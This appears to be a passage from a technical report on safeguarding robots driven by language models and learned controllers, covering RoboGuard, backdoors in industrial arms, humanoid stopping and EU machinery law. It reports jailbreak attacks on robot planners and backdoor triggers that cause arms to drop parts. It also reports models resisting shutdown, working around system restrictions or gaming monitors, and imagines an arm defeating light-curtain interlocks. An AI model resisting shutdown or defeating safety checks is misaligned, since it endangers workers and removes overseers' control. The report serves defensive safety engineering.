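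That delay also makes the language model too slow to serve as an emergency stop, because an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels at least 2.5 metres between two such commands.

Most practical designs therefore use a separate system for fast control, often a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The language model supervises this system and can reject a proposed movement. In Berman and colleagues' tests, supervision usually made the arm somewhat worse at its tasks, although the strongest language models helped with tasks that the smaller network could not do alone.

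Models have improved quickly since then. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised ten tasks five times each with a simulated humanoid, then attempted each task in ten new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought, a task similar to the work in the castings cell. Nearly all the models failed at loading a dishwasher, with only five dishes in the rack after 90 episodes. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines several robot benchmarks, now ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot controller.

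An integrator could reasonably want such a model in a factory, but ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent. The score also measures only whether the part ended up in place, not whether the robot was safe while placing it.

In this test, each model carried only its own notes and code from practice into evaluation, and those files changed what it did next. Freezing a network's weights therefore doesn't freeze the robot's behaviour if the model can still write notes to itself. If a model noted that the robot is stopped less often when a pallet sits against the muting sensors, that note would have much the same effect as retraining. An integrator who relies on a frozen controller should also freeze the notes or review them as changes to the program.

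### Rules in the model's training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but those refusals may not carry over to physical tasks. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested several highly rated models on requests that a household or workplace robot might receive. Every model failed, according to Lindahl (2025), who summarised the work when a journal published it. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. Several also rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife at office workers.

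These results need some discounting because the researchers first posted the paper in June 2024, so the models are old by now. The models were also judging proposed tasks in text, and a "feasible" rating for a theft may only mean that a robot could physically do it. Still, the failure with the mobility aid is informative because the request sounds so much like tidying up. In a factory, "Clear that stand away" is also an ordinary instruction, but it is dangerous if the stand is holding up a part that somebody is working underneath.

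Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe in general, it may be better to validate the robot for one particular setting. This suits a factory. In the castings cell, the model could choose from a dozen commands that the integrator has assessed, none of which moves stands. The company would lose some of the flexibility it bought the model for.

Trained-in refusals are even weaker against someone trying to get around them. Barez reports that he and his colleagues used text alone to get a range of robots to do hazardous things. He concludes that safety should not depend on the model's decisions, and calls for a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the arms cannot enter.

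### RoboGuard, a check on the plan

Software placed between the model and the brake can check each plan before the robot carries it out. The best-tested example is RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built for robots that plan by calling simple commands such as "go to" and "inspect" (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025).

Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a few rules in plain language, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a list of the commands the robot can execute. As the robot runs, it uses its sensors to build a map that names the objects and regions around it and records which are reachable from where. A second language model, separate from the planner, uses the map to work out what each rule means in that place and writes the results in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true over time.

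In one of their examples, the map contains a person, a drill and a doorway. The second model produced these constraints:

| Constraint in temporal logic | In words |
|---|---|
| G(¬goto(person)) | Never go to the person |
| G(¬inspect(drill)) | Never inspect the drill |
| G(goto(doorway) → F(¬goto(doorway))) | After going to the doorway, eventually do something else |

G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". RoboGuard joins the constraints with "and", so a plan has to satisfy all of them.

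The last step uses no language model. A standard algorithm converts the combined formula into a finite-state machine, a list of situations, or states, with rules for moving between them. RoboGuard runs the proposed plan through this machine one command at a time. If the plan finishes in a permitted state, the robot may execute it unchanged. Otherwise RoboGuard rejects the whole plan and substitutes the safety constraints. A plan that goes to the desk and then to the person would fail at its second command, regardless of the planner's justification.

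The second model, which writes the constraints, never receives the user's request. This is the main strength of the design, because a cleverly worded request may mislead the planner.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone. They worded each request ten ways and tried each wording in three simulated settings, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The planner refused almost all direct harmful requests, so the more informative results come from an automated attack designed to overcome those refusals.

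| Test in simulation | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests carried out, attack prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, attack adapted to RoboGuard from outside | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, attacker able to read RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, the attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and in none of 35 attempts with it. If the attack's true success rate against RoboGuard were 8 percent, 35 attempts would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The physical trials are therefore consistent with the simulation and don't show that RoboGuard works better on real robots.

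A drop from 92 percent to 2.3 percent is a large improvement for one extra query to a language model, but 2.3 percent is still far too high for a safety function. If each attempt succeeded independently with a 2.3 percent chance, an attacker who made 30 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A company could reduce this risk by suspending the robot after a few rejected plans until someone has checked the log.

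RoboGuard guarantees that the robot's plan always satisfies the constraints, so its failures come from the constraints themselves. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the second model from reasoning step by step, the attack's success rate in an office building rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. In the example with the drill, the model then left out the constraint about the person and banned the doorway altogether. The constraints it wrote with step-by-step reasoning also contain a small error. The model reasoned that the robot must leave the doorway immediately, but the formula requires only that it do something else eventually, so a robot could stand in the doorway for an hour and still satisfy it.

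The researchers name two further limitations. Temporal logic of this kind handles continuous quantities such as speed and force poorly, so RoboGuard could approve a trip to the conveyor without limiting how fast the arm swings on the way. A barrier-based filter could add that limit. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one physical trial, the robot was ordered to find a person and collide with them. At first the map was empty and no constraint applied. Once the robot's sensors had added a person to the map, RoboGuard produced the constraint and blocked the collision. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have produced the constraint.

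In these experiments, the planner and the second model used the same map and were both versions of GPT-4o, so a single fault could make both fail. Using a different model for the constraints would reduce this risk a little, and a separate sensor for detecting people would reduce it more.

### Planted behaviour that stays within the limits

RoboGuard checks plans written as commands, but a vision-language-action model or a similar network produces movements without a written plan to check. A fault in the network's training can stay hidden until something triggers it. A backdoor is a fault of this kind that someone creates deliberately, by tampering with the training examples so that the robot works normally until a chosen cue appears and then does something else.

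Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested backdoors on two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, with two sorting and packing tasks. The arms did their proper work in 37 of 40 runs without the cue that triggers the backdoor, and carried out the planted action, such as dropping a part in mid-lift, in 36 of 40 runs with it. An acceptance test without the cue would have shown that the arms usually worked properly, but would not have revealed the backdoors.

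The researchers argue that two common kinds of monitor would miss this attack. A filter that enforces limits on position, torque and force would not intervene, because opening a gripper breaks none of them. A learned monitor that looks for unusual camera images may not flag the cue, because it is an ordinary workshop object. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper reports no runs with either kind of monitor switched on, so its conclusion that the attack gets past conventional filters is untested.

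The paper tests two defences. Further training on clean examples failed, and the arm completed none of its five sorting runs with the cue present. The other defence blanks out suspicious parts of the camera image that are irrelevant to the task, before the image reaches the network. With this defence the arm completed all five runs, but the paper also counts one successful attack among the five, which is hard to reconcile. The defence slowed the arm slightly, from 32 cycles in ten minutes to 29, on a compact computer of the kind a factory might install. It does not protect against a cue on the workpiece itself, and five runs are too few to establish how reliable it is.

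A company can also protect itself earlier by recording the source of every training example and having someone replay those from outside the company. This is tedious for a large data set but quite feasible for the few dozen demonstrations used to train these arms.

A light curtain still stops an arm with a backdoor, but the curtain's distance is set only for the arm's reach and movement, and a dropped casting can travel further. Suppose the arm is swinging outwards at 2 metres per second and releases a casting at the edge of its reach, 1.5 metres above the floor. The casting falls for 0.55 seconds and lands 1.1 metres away, past a curtain at 676 millimetres. Even if nobody had found the backdoor, a safety-rated speed limit of 1 metre per second would cut the landing distance to 0.55 metres, inside the curtain, though the casting might still roll.

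### Models that work around a stop

A model that nobody has tampered with may also interfere with a stop. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a demonstration in which a language model directing a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this less frequent but did not eliminate it in the simulated trials.

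Resistance to shutdown may result from unclear instructions rather than a wish to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier Palisade test that used software rather than a robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro had treated finishing its task as the main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle to it. When the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

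Unclear instructions do not seem to fully explain shutdown resistance, however. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter et al. (2026) agree that clarity matters but report that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve other models in those experiments count against the idea that resistance is widespread.

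The disagreement about causes matters less to somebody designing an interlock than it might seem, because factory instructions are often unclear. A supervisor who tells the robot to fill the rack before the truck leaves will rarely add that a light-curtain stop takes priority, and a person would not need telling. Writing that priority into the model's standing instructions evidently helps. The robot dog's shutdown, though, depended on software that the model could change. A contactor in the castings cell works without such software, so the model could not have blocked a shutdown there in the same way.

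Similar behaviour has also occurred outside experiments designed to look for it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models met a restriction on a computer system and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and no robots were involved. The cases are relevant because a safety setting that a model can edit is also a restriction on a computer system.

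### Keeping the safety settings out of reach

An integrator can find out whether the computer that runs the model can reach the safety settings, so this is a better question than whether the model would ever try to reach them. Research set-ups often rely on a person to prevent this. In June 2026, Anthropic had a researcher plug a laptop running Claude into a robot dog and approve the model's commands. This is sensible in a laboratory, where the person has one robot to watch, but somebody who approves commands all day on a factory floor will probably start approving them without reading them.

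It is more reliable to give the model's computer no route to the safety controller. In the castings cell, the model could run on a computer that sends requests such as "stack the next casting" to the robot's motion controller. The safety controller would be on a separate network with no wired or wireless link to that computer, and a technician would change its settings by connecting a dedicated laptop at the cabinet. The model does need a signal when the arm is stopped, or it may keep planning as though the arm were moving. A simple one-way electrical output can carry that signal.

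A firewall between the two networks is cheaper but weaker, because it is software whose own settings must also be kept out of reach. Many arms also house the motion and safety functions in one cabinet and let technicians edit both from the same teach pendant. The cybersecurity clause of ISO 10218 is too short to cover these details, so the integrator should ask the maker which connections can write to the safety settings. During commissioning, and after every change to the network, somebody should confirm from the model's computer that none of the settings can be edited.

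Safety settings such as the speed limit, the boundary of the arm's reach and the conditions for muting the curtain need protection even on a separate network, because people move laptops and plug cables into the wrong socket. A well-protected controller accepts new values only when the arm is stopped and a person has turned a key at the cabinet, and it then displays the values for that person to confirm. A key is safer than a password, which the model might read, and it should be kept where the arm can't reach it.

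Some designs may need the model to influence a limit, for instance to slow the arm when it is carrying something fragile. The safety controller can allow this in one direction only:

speed limit in force = the lower of the fixed limit and the requested limit

With a fixed limit of 1,000 millimetres per second, a request for 250 slows the arm to 250, but a request for 2,000 leaves the limit at 1,000. RoboGuard could be connected in the same way, able to add a stop but not cancel one. Its mistakes would then reduce production without weakening the light curtain.

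Firmware, the program inside the safety controller, needs a different kind of protection, because whoever replaces it can replace every rule it enforces. The maker signs each version with a secret key. The controller checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures, and rejects any program that fails the check. Changing even one character of the program makes the check fail. The controller should also reject old versions with known faults, since their signatures are still valid. A valid signature shows that the program came from the maker and has not been altered since it was signed, but not that the program is correct. The signature also does not cover the settings, which differ between factories.

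These measures don't prevent the robot from defeating the interlocks in ways that avoid the network. The arm can still push a pallet against the muting sensors, and the model can still write to people. For example, it could tell the technician on shift that the lowest beams of the curtain caused twenty stops today and that output would rise if the safety controller ignored them. Both claims may be true, and the technician has the key. The company can route such messages to the person responsible for the cell's risk assessment, who should treat them as proposals to change the design.

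## Hardware safety chains tested on a walking robot

Contactors protect people from a misbehaving robot arm by cutting its power, which works because the arm stays put without it. A walking robot falls over without power, so its stop has to be a command to the software that keeps it upright. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens published a study of how much of a conventional safety chain still works when the stop depends on that software. They built a chain from certified industrial parts around a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid, and examined which links they could rate for reliability.

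### Why the last link has no rating

The robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor, in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. The conveyor closed off most of the cell's edge, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If a person or the robot broke a beam, or somebody pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop message over a wireless network. The robot then had to stop in a balanced stance and stay still until an operator acknowledged the stop at a control panel.

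Wireless networks lose and delay messages, so the link used PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds a sequence number, a checksum and a time limit to each message. The receiver can then detect a missing or damaged message, even though the network has no safety rating. If no valid message arrives within 192 milliseconds, the robot has to stop, just as a conventional machine stops when a cable is cut.

On the robot, a software version of an industrial controller receives the message and commands the walking software to halt. Both programs run on the robot's ordinary Linux computer.

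An engineer can add up the dangerous failure rates from the makers' data as far as the point where the message leaves the safety controller, as Siemens does in its calculation for an emergency stop. Siemens' calculation ends with two contactors, but the humanoid cell has none. Rating the walking software in their place would require knowing how often it fails dangerously and what share of those failures its own tests detect. Nobody has established either figure for Unitree's proprietary software, and the computer it runs on is not safety-rated. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no performance level for the complete system.

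The part they could rate is also weaker than they suggest. They describe the external chain as capable of PL e, but their parts list includes a deTec2 Core light curtain, which its maker, SICK, describes as a Type 2 device. Type 2 devices may protect machines only up to PL c, and a robot's protective stop usually requires PL d. The data sheet for one curtain in the range, SICK's *C2C-SA09010A10000*, gives 31 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which is low enough for PL e, but the Type 2 limit still applies. This shortfall is easy to correct because SICK also sells a curtain certified for PL e, but no comparable replacement exists for the walking software.

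The stop's category is also uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to stop category 1, in which the power goes off once the machine is still. Their robot, however, needs power to stay standing, so the stop looks more like category 2, in which the power stays on. In a conventional category 2 stop, a monitor can cut the power if the machine moves again, but doing that here would make the robot fall.

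The stop relies on software on the robot's computer, which may be the same software that made the stop necessary. A fault that froze the computer could disable both the walking software and the program that receives stop messages. A language model with permission to change files on that computer could also disable the receiving program. The external safety controller could keep sending stop messages, but it has no other way to stop the robot.

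### How long the stop takes

The time from a broken beam to a standstill is the sum of six steps:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 ms | Settings |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15 to 40 ms | Measurement |
| Message crosses the wireless network | 30 to 39 ms, limit 192 ms | Measurement and settings |
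| Robot receives the message | 5 to 20 ms | Measurement |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300 to 1,000 ms | Measurement from video |

With a wireless delay of 39 milliseconds, the longest times add up to 1.12 seconds, which Ding and colleagues round to 1.1. The robot's own stop accounts for almost nine tenths of that total. However, a message can take up to 192 milliseconds and still arrive within the time limit, so a worst-case calculation should use 192 instead of 39, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds.

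Some stops may take longer than 1 second, because the time depends on when in the stride the command arrives. The robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to place that foot before it can stand still, and braking too hard can tip it over. The study does not state how many stops the range of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds covers, or when in the stride they began.

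The researchers also tested connection failures. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired network link and stopped the safety controller's processor, with three trials of each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

This is good evidence that losing the signal can stop the robot, but 12 trials without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of up to 22 percent. The slowest trial also took slightly longer than the budget allows, since the 192-millisecond limit, the reception time and the longest stop add up to about 1.2 seconds. Ding and colleagues think the results match the budget, but a designer who needs a worst case should use the longer time and add a margin.

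They had planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations. In some, a person would break the light curtain while the robot was walking, picking up the cube or putting it down. In others, somebody would press the emergency stop while the robot was walking or handling the cube. The study gives no separate results for these trials, although they come closest to what the safety chain is for. It also leaves several measurements to later work:

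- the distance the robot travels while stopping at different speeds
- the number of needless stops
- the robot's availability after repeated stops and restarts
- the amount of data loss the wireless link can tolerate
- the failure rate of the parts installed in this cell

A one-inch cube barely affects the robot's balance. A heavy casting held in front of the body would affect it much more, so a factory would have to repeat the tests with its own loads.

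### Where the light curtain would have to stand

In the separation formula from ISO 13855, the stopping time matters more than anything else here. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers

1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 metres

before the robot is still. This is more than the cell's shorter side. If the open side were one of the long ones, a curtain along the cell's edge would leave the robot nowhere to work. If it were a short one, the robot would have to keep its whole body, including its arms, within the farthest 1.24 metres. The curtain could stand outside the cell, but the factory would lose the floor space in between. Ding and colleagues give the formula but no distance for their own cell.

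The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. If it approaches at 0.5 metres per second and slows down evenly during the last second, it covers another 0.3 metres, which brings the separation to about 2.06 metres. Ding and colleagues restrict the robot's route and commanded speed, but they don't describe a safety-rated device that enforces either limit. A retrained policy that walked faster would need more space.

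The curtain could be closer to the robot if the robot stopped faster. At a distance of 1 metre, a robot that is not approaching the curtain would have to stop within about half a second of receiving the command. The robot sometimes stops that quickly, but the distance has to allow for its slowest stop. The formula also does not account for a fall, in which the robot's head and arms could land well beyond its feet.

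### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A robot could reduce the risk of falling by checking continuously whether it can still stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate, for any state x of a G1,

V(x) = the probability that a stop begun in x ends in a stable standing pose, with no fall or collision on the way

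The state describes the robot's posture and movement. If the estimate falls too low, the monitor triggers the stop while the robot can still stop safely.

To get training examples, the researchers recorded the robot as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They loaded the recorded states into a simulator, triggered a stop from each and noted the outcome. Because most states were easy to classify, they took more examples from the parts of the task where the network was making mistakes. Trained on about 7,300 examples, the network recognised 87.9 percent of unsafe states in simulation, compared with 78.3 percent for a network trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples.

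When the researchers sampled evenly, stopping would itself have ended badly in about 28 percent of the simulated states and 35 percent of those recorded on the real robot. In simulation, the usual cause was an upper-body collision while the legs stayed still. The stop moved the arms to a fixed posture without accounting for the conveyor, so it could fail while the robot was reaching for an object. A stop movement designed for this cell might prevent many of those collisions, which would be better than predicting them.

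On five new runs by the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1 percent of unsafe states and 70.0 percent of safe ones. It would have stopped the robot needlessly in the remaining safe states. The recorded movements were real, but simulated stops determined which states counted as safe. Raising the floor's friction in simulation reduced the share of unsafe states that the monitor recognised from 88.8 to 74.7 percent, probably because the robot's feet gripped when they would otherwise have slipped a little.

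An engineer can make the monitor more cautious by changing its threshold, at the cost of more needless stops. These are the results of a separate simulation test:

| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.51 | 88.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.55 | 96.8% | 89.1% |

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 percent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, a grade in a parallel system of standards that roughly corresponds to PL d. This is a mistake, because for a function in frequent use SIL 2 limits dangerous failures per hour. Suppose that a cell stops its robot 60 times a day, or 2.5 times an hour, at random moments. If 28 percent of stops would be unsafe and the monitor misses 0.62 percent of those, the rate of unsafe stops it fails to predict is

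2.5 × 0.28 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.0043 per hour

or about one every ten days. The SIL 2 limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours. For safety functions needed no more than once a year, the general standard IEC 61508 does allow SIL 2 with almost a 1 percent chance of failure each time, but a robot's stop is in use far more often than that.

The monitor's mistakes also differ from random hardware faults because they may recur whenever the robot returns to the same state. If a policy kept learning and lost reward whenever the monitor stopped it, training could favour unsafe states that the monitor wrongly approves. The agent in Road Runner exploited its learned blocker in this way. Sun and colleagues did not test their monitor against a policy that learned to avoid it. Three of them, Ding, Cui and Wang, later worked on the Siemens study, which concludes that a monitor of this kind cannot by itself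 provide a certifiable failure rate.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained the stopping movement as well as the predictions. One network estimates the probability that the stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to a state in which it would fall. Both estimates must be acceptable at five successive checks, 0.02 seconds apart. Otherwise the robot switches to a damped fall, in which its joints resist the motion so that it falls less violently.

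In simulation, the stopping movement succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 attempts that began from recorded human motions. The success rate stayed above 94 percent at speeds below 2 metres per second and declined between 2 and 3. In another simulated test, the predictions wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed. They also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded, so about two thirds of the resulting falls would be unnecessary. An unnecessary fall mainly risks damage to the robot when nobody is nearby, but the fall could be the greater danger when a person is beside it.

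The researchers also made 150 attempts on a real G1. On the three easiest motions, 5 of 90 stops failed, and on the hardest, 28 of 30 did. They did not record the robot's posture, so they inferred the failures from the predictors' own readings. These trials are therefore weaker evidence about the predictors than one would expect from 150 attempts.

A company can retrain the robot's task controller without changing the stopping policy, because that policy receives no information about the task. But the retrained controller may spend more time at speeds or in postures from which no stop works. The company should measure how often the robot is in these states after each retraining, even if the stopping software is the same.

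### How Agility Robotics designs the stop

The American company Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for its humanoid robot, Digit, in 2025. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over. This is closer to a conventional machine's stop than the Siemens design is, because it ends with the power off. The announcement gives a rating of PL d for the functions of Digit's safety controller, but no failure rate for the balancing that has to work before the power goes off.

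Agility's earlier Digit robots had to work behind barriers. In September 2026, the company unveiled Digit 5, which is meant to work without them. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes sensors and AI software that detect people nearby, and a software-based safety system that makes the robot stop or sit down. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), Agility's technology chief says the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

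Sitting is a promising response because a seated robot has less far to fall and may be stable without power. If it is stable, a contactor could safely finish the stop. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes a similar sequence in which the robot recognises a person, then powers off parts of itself. The software still has to recognise the person and complete the movement in time.

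Agility is using a computer and safety software from NVIDIA to detect people. In June 2026, Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported that the certification body TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting both for readiness. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes equipment that Agility has added from FORT Robotics. A supervisor can stop a robot with a handheld pendant, and sensors away from the robot extend the area in which the system can detect people. These sensors could detect someone the robot's own cameras cannot see, but the robot still has to stop without falling.

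Claims Journal reports that the company's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below one per 21,700 hours or so. PL d requires a rate of no more than one per million hours. The robots also worked behind barriers, so their record provides little evidence about stopping beside people.

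### When a robot loses its authorization

A factory may also want to stop a robot when nobody is in danger, for example because a supervisor cancels its task or the company suspends a new version of the robot's policy. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) proposes that engineers define an approved exit state for such cases, because stopping halfway through a physical action can create a new risk. Some exits may already exist in a machine's safety functions or in industrial standards for machine states and batch processes, but engineers should check that they cover every stage of the work.

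If a humanoid loses its authorization in mid-step while carrying a casting, a suitable way to shut down might be to put its foot down, lower the casting onto the nearest clear surface, sit, and then switch off its motors. An instruction simply to halt would leave most of these steps unspecified.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorization at random points and checking the machine's behavior against the approved exit. This suits a walking robot well because a test that always interrupts it at the same point in its stride could miss the points where interruption is dangerous. He also recommends recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuators and who approved the exit.

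A robot with a planned exit still needs an emergency stop. The same controller can reasonably put the casting down at the end of a shift, but another program should take over if the company has withdrawn authorization because the controller behaved dangerously. That program would need to be shown reliable separately, and on a humanoid it would still have to keep the robot balanced.

### Arms and wheeled robots

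The stop can be independent of the controller on an arm bolted to the floor or a robot on a stable wheeled base, because brakes that close when power is lost can hold either machine still. A wheeled robot needs a wireless link too, but a safety-rated receiver on board can open a contactor when the messages stop. The same communication-loss trials would then end with the motors off, whatever the policy commanded.

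| Robot | Independent way to stop it | What a learned controller can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Cut the power and apply the brakes | Speed, load and grip |
| Stable wheeled robot | Cut the power and apply the brakes | Speed, load and position on a slope |
| Walking robot | Cut the power and let it fall, unless its posture is stable | Whether it can stop without falling |

A wheeled robot still needs room to brake, and a tall one may tip over if it brakes too hard. A robot that balances on two wheels falls when its power is cut, as a humanoid does. But if the floor is flat and the work needs only arms and mobility, a stable wheeled base lets the company use a learned controller and keep an independent power cut.

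If the work does need legs, the company can still use a power cut as a backup, as long as it keeps people beyond the distance the robot could reach in a fall. The safety controller would first command a balanced stop. If the robot was still moving after a fixed time, an onboard safety-rated device would cut the power and let it fall.

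## Laws and standards for machines that learn

From 20 January 2027, makers of walking robots and fixed arms will have to meet the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It refers directly to learning and replaces a directive from 2006. Dealers may keep selling machines that reached the market under the old directive, so robots without the new protections will remain in factories for years.

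### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

Three requirements apply only to machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with some autonomy. First, the control system must keep such a machine within its "defined task and movement space". In the castings cell, a safety-rated boundary on the arm's reach would enforce the movement space and stop the arm from swinging castings over the light curtain. The task is harder to enforce. The muting sensors are inside the movement space, so the boundary would not stop the arm from pushing a pallet against them, and whether that push falls outside the task depends on how the maker described the task. If the description is "Stack castings on the rack", the answer is unclear. The maker could exclude the push by writing "Touch only castings and the rack", but no ordinary safety device could check whether the arm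 was touching anything else.

Software-based safety systems on such a machine must also record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. Read literally, this includes every time the safety controller mutes the curtain, so the records would cover a whole month of pallet-pushing. But the law requires these records only so that a national authority can check whether the machine conforms. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a person and leaves no record that the driver or a safety representative could use to find the cause. If the braking counts as self-evolving, the new rule should ensure that a record exists, but it gives neither the driver nor the representative a right to see it.

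Finally, it must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe. The Regulation does not define a correction. For a retrained arm, it presumably includes restoring an earlier version of the policy, so a factory should keep one. A robot whose language model could block a correction would probably breach this requirement.

A rule for all machines deals with tampering more directly. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. The design must then prevent both the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This requirement covers tampering by the machine itself, which the main robot standards do not.

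Other parts of the Regulation reflect the older view. They define foreseeable misuse as something that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and they require the risk assessment to include hazards from learning only if those hazards are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. An integrator who reads this narrowly could leave out the possibility that an arm learns to push pallets against sensors, because nobody intends it to, although the general duty to identify hazards should require its inclusion.

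### Evidence of intervention

Machines will also have to collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in their software, its configuration, or hardware that gives access to safety-critical software. A log of interventions and of each new version of the safety software must remain available for five years after the upload. This makes tamper-evident design, until now mostly good practice, a legal duty. If a technician made the safety controller ignore the lowest beams of the curtain, the machine would have to keep evidence of the change. The arm's push on the pallet changes no software or settings, so it would appear only in the record of safety decisions.

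According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four European associations of machine makers asked for the rules on tampering to be postponed until 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. They argued that the relevant standards would arrive too late, and some manufacturers put the extra cost at five million euros. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that makers had known about the requirement for years, and that users would later struggle to tell protected machines from unprotected ones sold during the delay.

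The late standards cause difficulty for small companies, but companies can keep a basic event log without a new standard. Neither the consolidated text of May 2026 nor the July amendment grants the delay. A separate proposal in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) would amend the Regulation again, on digitalisation and common specifications.

### When an outsider has to assess the machine

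Makers can assess most machinery themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that a third party must assess. The third party is normally a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Two of the six categories involve learning. One covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to provide a safety function, and the other covers machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the third party assesses only the built-in system.

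The castings cell would therefore need no outside assessment if its light curtain and safety controller were conventional, regardless of how the arm's policy learned to move. A notified body would examine a learned camera that stops the arm, but not a learned policy that could defeat an ordinary light curtain. This follows the traditional view that the motion program does not matter for safety.

The lawmakers also left "self-evolving" undefined. A maker might train a camera to recognise people, freeze the network and sell it. If the term means that behaviour continues to change after the sale, the camera falls outside the two categories. It would then probably count as an ordinary device for detecting people, which the maker may assess alone if it follows harmonised standards that fully cover the device. If the term means that the behaviour came from training, a notified body must assess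 the camera. The industry associations complained of this uncertainty, while ETUC considers the text clear enough. The second, wider reading is safer, because a frozen network can still fail to recognise somebody in an unusual posture.

A company that retrains a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties if the retraining counts as a substantial modification, which is narrowly defined. The original maker must not have planned the change, and the change must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new measures for stability or strength, or extra guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system.

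In the castings cell, retraining lengthened the arm's stopping time, so the curtain had to stand further away. Moving a curtain adds no device and may leave the safety controller unchanged. The retraining might therefore not count as a substantial modification, even though it made the cell dangerous until somebody moved the curtain. In that case, the employer would still have duties under workplace safety law, but nobody would have to repeat the manufacturer's assessment.

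### How the AI Act now applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was originally going to apply its requirements to high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026 the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved machinery from Section A of an annex to the Act, where the requirements apply directly, to Section B, where they mostly do not. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

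The Commission must carry over the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and its duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Those duties would help investigators after an injury, but they would probably not reveal that a safeguard had been defeated if nobody was hurt.

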